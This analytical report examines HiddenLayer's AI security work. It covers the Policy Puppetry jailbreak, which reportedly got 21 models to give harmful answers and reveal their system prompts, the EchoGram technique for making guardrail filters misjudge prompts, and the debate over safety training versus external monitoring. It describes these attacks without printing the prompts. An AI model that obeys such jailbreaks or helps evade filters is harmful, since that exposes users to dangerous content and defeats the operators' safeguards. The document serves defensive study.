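Security companies have found suspicious graphs on public hubs, but a suspicious graph may not be an attack. Childress and colleagues reported that Guardian, a scanner made by the security company Protect AI, had examined 4.47 million versions of models on Hugging Face and produced about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious findings in 51,700 models. Those findings covered every kind of problem. Some were possible graph backdoors, including one in a public file called SoccerTwos.

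As of July 2025, Childress and colleagues knew of no public analysis showing that anyone could trigger one of the flagged branches, so they treated the branches as suspicious rather than as confirmed backdoors. No confirmed attack using a graph backdoor appears to have become public since.

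## The Policy Puppetry jailbreak and the case for controls outside the model

Policy Puppetry, which HiddenLayer published in April 2025, was a reusable jailbreak that worked on language models from many developers. Like other jailbreaks, it did not require tampering with a model or persuading anyone to open a file. Conor McCauley, Kenneth Yeung, Jason Martin and Kasimir Schulz wrote up the work and concluded that models cannot reliably monitor their own behavior and therefore need external controls.

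### The April 2025 results

The team first targeted only OpenAI's GPT-4o. In Forbes' *One Prompt Can Bypass Every Major LLM’s Safeguards* (2025), McCauley said the researchers were surprised when the same prompt worked on practically every other model they tried. They reported success on all 21 models they listed, which came from eight providers (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Qwen). Three of the models required a small adjustment to the standard prompt. CPO Magazine's *HiddenLayer Prompt Injection Attack Able to Break the Guardrails* names them as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini.

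HiddenLayer called the technique universal, meaning that it works for many kinds of harmful request, and transferable, meaning that it works on many models. The requests included ones about chemical and biological attacks, mass violence and self-harm. An attacker with such a jailbreak does not need a new one for each question or chatbot. The technique also got models to reveal their system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot and usually keeps private.

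Microsoft's security team had already published a jailbreak a month earlier that worked in its tests on a broad range of leading models. According to CPO Magazine, HiddenLayer's addition was a single prompt that needed little or no change from one model to the next.

The team's table of results gives only a yes or a no for each model, without the number of attempts or the success rate. If a prompt works with probability *p* on each try, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 5%, twenty tries give a 64% chance of at least one success. A model that refuses 19 times out of 20 could therefore get the same "yes" as a model that never refuses. The difference matters a great deal to a company estimating how often its chatbot will misbehave, but less to a determined attacker, who can try again for what CPO Magazine put at well under a cent per attempt.

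A "yes" also doesn't mean the answer was correct, or detailed enough to help anyone do harm. Because every model ended up with a "yes", readers can't use the table to rank them.

It does support the narrower claim that in April 2025, none of the eight providers had trained the listed models well enough to refuse every version of this prompt, since one success per model is enough to show this. Press coverage went somewhat further than HiddenLayer, which wrote of "almost all" leading models. SecurityWeek's headline was *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to ‘Policy Puppetry’ Prompt Injection Attack*, and the Forbes headline used the word "every". Neither article quoted any of the developers.

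### From a shared failure to external controls

Martin told Forbes that the weakness was "rooted deep in the model's training data" and harder to fix than an ordinary flaw in code. SecurityWeek concluded that models cannot truly monitor themselves for dangerous content and need additional security tools.

The argument depends on the jailbreak having worked on models from eight providers. Because they trained their models separately, the shared weakness probably comes from something common to their methods or data, rather than from careless training at one company. If so, training a model to refuse this particular prompt may leave it open to the next one.

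That is a good reason to think safety training was insufficient, but not that it was useless. Because of it, people who want a harmful answer have to find or copy a jailbreak instead of simply asking, and some will not bother. Its effects are also stored in the weights, so someone who runs a downloaded model at home can leave out every external filter but has to do extra work to remove the refusals.

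Even if safety training is insufficient, external controls are worth buying only if they catch attacks that the training misses. Neither Forbes nor SecurityWeek reported a test of whether a filter would have stopped the Policy Puppetry prompts. If safety training and a filter each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% get through both when the failures are unrelated, but 10% still get through when the same attacks beat both.

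HiddenLayer's own research suggests that some overlap is likely. Later in 2025 it published EchoGram, a technique for making filters misjudge prompts. Hackread's *EchoGram Flaw Bypasses Guardrails in Major LLMs* explains that the filters EchoGram targeted are trained on large collections of past examples to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. They can therefore have blind spots for much the same reason as the models they protect.

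EchoGram made filters approve malicious prompts, which then reached the model with their meaning intact. According to eSecurity Planet's *EchoGram*, it could also make filters raise large numbers of false alarms. This is useful to attackers because security staff who see too many false alarms may start to ignore real ones. An older version of HiddenLayer's own defence system was among the filters that failed.

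An operator can update a filter in response to a new jailbreak without retraining the model, which is slow and expensive. A filter on the output also checks the answer itself, so an attacker who has disguised the request may still have to disguise the reply. But an attacker who knows about the filter can design a prompt to get past both the filter and the model, so a filter's success against ordinary jailbreaks is weak evidence of how well it will work against that attacker.

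In *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), HiddenLayer told customers to "move beyond guardrails" and supplement filters with monitoring, regular attack testing and incident response plans. It also told them to assume that attackers can exploit any AI system, and to design for containment.

Containment is the most convincing item on that list, because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. Malcolm Harkins, HiddenLayer's chief trust and security officer, warned in the Forbes article that a jailbroken medical chatbot might expose patients' private data. A filter might miss the jailbreak prompt, but a chatbot with no access to patient records can't disclose them. Containment helps much less against the dangers that Policy Puppetry was mainly used to demonstrate, because a model can describe a weapon from what it learned in training alone.

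### What developers do

Some developers no longer rely on safety training alone. Anthropic uses classifiers, which sort traffic into acceptable and suspicious, and probes, which check the values a model computes internally for warning signs. It also has a team that investigates suspicious accounts. Between March 2025 and March 2026, it banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. It found them through a combination of automated safeguards and investigation, then used what it learned from them to update the classifiers and extend the probes.

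This is better support for external controls than anything HiddenLayer could publish about its own products, because Anthropic would save money and effort if safety training were enough. No one can tell from the 832 bans how many misusers Anthropic missed, though, and the bans concern hacking in general rather than jailbreaks.

Anthropic's approach also complicates the idea that protection should come from outside. Probes need access to a model's internals, and account investigations need a history of what each user has done. The developer of a hosted model has both, while a security vendor may see only its own customers' traffic. In a 2026 podcast, HiddenLayer's chief executive, Chris Sestito, argued that guardrails should not come from the company that builds the model. An outside company does have less reason to play down a model's failures, but Sestito also sells guardrails of the kind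 he recommends. When an organisation downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines, the developer cannot watch how people use it, so the organisation has to supply any monitoring itself.

### Bonner's own view

Bonner has argued for monitoring since HiddenLayer's first year. When announcing the company's research team in August 2022, Bonner promised to help develop countermeasures "through the monitoring of deployed models" and to give defenders ways to respond to attacks. Help Net Security published the same statement in *HiddenLayer forms a Synaptic Adversarial Intelligence team*.

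That October the company launched a product to do this. In its press release, HiddenLayer (2022) credited Bonner with explaining the product on the team's blog, but the post, *Safeguarding AI with AI Detection and Response*, now carries another name (Avendano, 2022), so it is unclear how much of the argument is Bonner's. The post argues that the usual approach of making models more robust also makes them slower, less accurate and more expensive to retrain. It recommends watching a model's inputs and outputs instead, and limiting, blocking or misleading anyone who appears to be attacking it.

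HiddenLayer tried four known attacks for the post, designed to get malware past a detector, make an image classifier misidentify a face's gender, get past a fraud check and copy a model by querying it. The malware attack set off what Avendano called "a flurry of alerts". For the others, the post mostly explains how monitoring could detect them, and it gives no detection rates or counts of false alarms.

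Monitoring is promising against these attacks because the attacker typically sends a model many slightly different inputs and learns from its answers, which makes the traffic look unusual. A jailbreak may need only one prompt. If so, a monitor has no pattern to detect over time and has to recognise the jailbreak from the prompt or the answer alone. EchoGram made filters fail at that task. The 2022 argument for monitoring also predates the release of ChatGPT. It concerned classifiers and did not address safety training in chatbots.

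Bonner's most recent signed work on jailbreaks appears to be *DeepSh\*t* (Martin, Stangl and colleagues, 2025), a January 2025 assessment of the Chinese language model DeepSeek-R1 that he wrote with eight others. The team wrote that language models had "greatly improved" in their resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection over the previous year, but that several old jailbreaks worked on DeepSeek-R1, including one from two years earlier that newer models mostly resisted. They advised companies not to use the model in live products until others had tested it further, and suggested three HiddenLayer products that could help.

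The assessment is more favourable to safety training than the company's later statements. If most new models resist a jailbreak that worked two years earlier, developers can fix known weaknesses, though some do it better than others. Martin and Yeung signed both this post and Policy Puppetry, which followed three months later. The two results are compatible, because a model can resist every old jailbreak and still be vulnerable to a new one. Together they suggest that safety training was improving but still unreliable.

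Bonner appears not to have commented publicly on Policy Puppetry, or on whether safety training alone could ever be enough. His colleagues made the stronger claim that models cannot police themselves.

Sestito has gone further. According to a summary of his podcast interview on HiddenLayer's news page, he explains why a jailbreak that the company published two years earlier "still works on every major model". If true, this would be more serious than the 2025 results, because developers would have had two years to fix a known problem. But the summary doesn't name the jailbreak, give any success rates or list the models, whereas the 2025 table at least identified what the team had tested.

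### The AI Threat Landscape Reports

HiddenLayer also supports its case with an annual survey of people who manage technology or security at other companies. It publishes their answers in its *AI Threat Landscape Report*, along with its own account of recent attacks. HiddenLayer (2024) published the first report in March 2024, and two more have followed. Among other topics, HiddenLayer asks about breaches and "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without their IT department's approval.

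| Report | People surveyed | Breaches of AI systems | Shadow AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 150 IT security and data science leaders | 77% had identified one in the past year | 61% called it a problem |
| 2025 | 250 IT leaders | 74% definitely knew of one in 2024 | 72% called it a major risk |
| 2026 | 250 IT and security leaders | 31% did not know whether they had had one | 76% called it a definite or probable problem |

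The figures don't form a reliable trend. In the 2025 release, HiddenLayer described the 74% as a rise from 67%, although the figure it published a year earlier was 77%. It may have counted only the respondents who were certain, but the release doesn't explain the difference. HiddenLayer (2026) reported that concern about shadow AI had risen 15 points from 61% in 2025, but the 2025 release gave 72%, which would make the rise four points. The 2026 release also describes 31% as "over a third" and gives the number of people surveyed as 250, while the report's web page gives it as "500+ security professionals".

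Small samples add to the uncertainty. Even if HiddenLayer had picked people at random, the 95% margin of error on a figure near 50% would be about 6 percentage points either way for 250 people and 8 for 150. A move from 67% to 74% could easily be chance. People who agree to answer a security company's questions about AI may also worry about the subject more than most.

A bigger difficulty is that it is unclear what respondents counted as a "breach". In the 2025 report, 45% of them traced breaches to malware in models from public repositories and 33% to chatbots. Yet when ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that January, the discovery was still news, and the models looked like a test. Companies may have kept many incidents quiet, as 45% of respondents said theirs had. Or respondents may have counted a blocked download or a scanner's warning as a breach. Either way, managers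 were reporting what they believed had happened, and nobody outside their companies could check their answers.

The research and advisory firm Gartner reported a lower figure. Gartner (2025) surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders in North America, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region between March and May 2025, and 32% said they had experienced an attack through the prompts of an AI application in the previous 12 months. This figure is not directly comparable with HiddenLayer's because Gartner asked a narrower question, and it too relied on what respondents reported. But the question covered the kind of attack discussed here, and if about a third of security leaders say they have faced it, it is not just a laboratory problem, though this doesn't mean that a third of the attacks succeeded.

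Since the 2026 report, HiddenLayer has added quarterly updates on new attacks, flaws, incidents and research. The first was HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape Report April-June Quarterly Update* (2026), and its *Innovation Hub* lists another for July to September. Bonner led the research team when the first annual report appeared, so he may well have contributed to the series, but the press releases for the three annual reports don't mention him. They quote Sestito, and the 2026 release also quotes Marta Janus.

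### HiddenLayer's commercial interest

HiddenLayer's recommendations often point readers to its own products. The Forbes article on Policy Puppetry names two of these products as examples of the external monitoring that companies need. All three annual survey releases and the DeepSeek assessment end with a description of what the company sells.

HiddenLayer has nevertheless published results that weaken its own case. EchoGram gave customers a reason to doubt filters, including HiddenLayer's, though the company could then offer them broader monitoring.

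Microsoft also found in March 2025 that one jailbreak could defeat models from several developers. Its venture fund has invested in HiddenLayer, which gives it a possible bias, but it also sells language models and had little to gain from making them look unsafe. Anthropic's safeguards show that a leading developer considers extra controls worth paying for. Neither is evidence that HiddenLayer's products work better than the controls a developer already provides. To compare them, a buyer would need an independent test of both against the same new jailbreaks, with success rates and false alarms reported for each.
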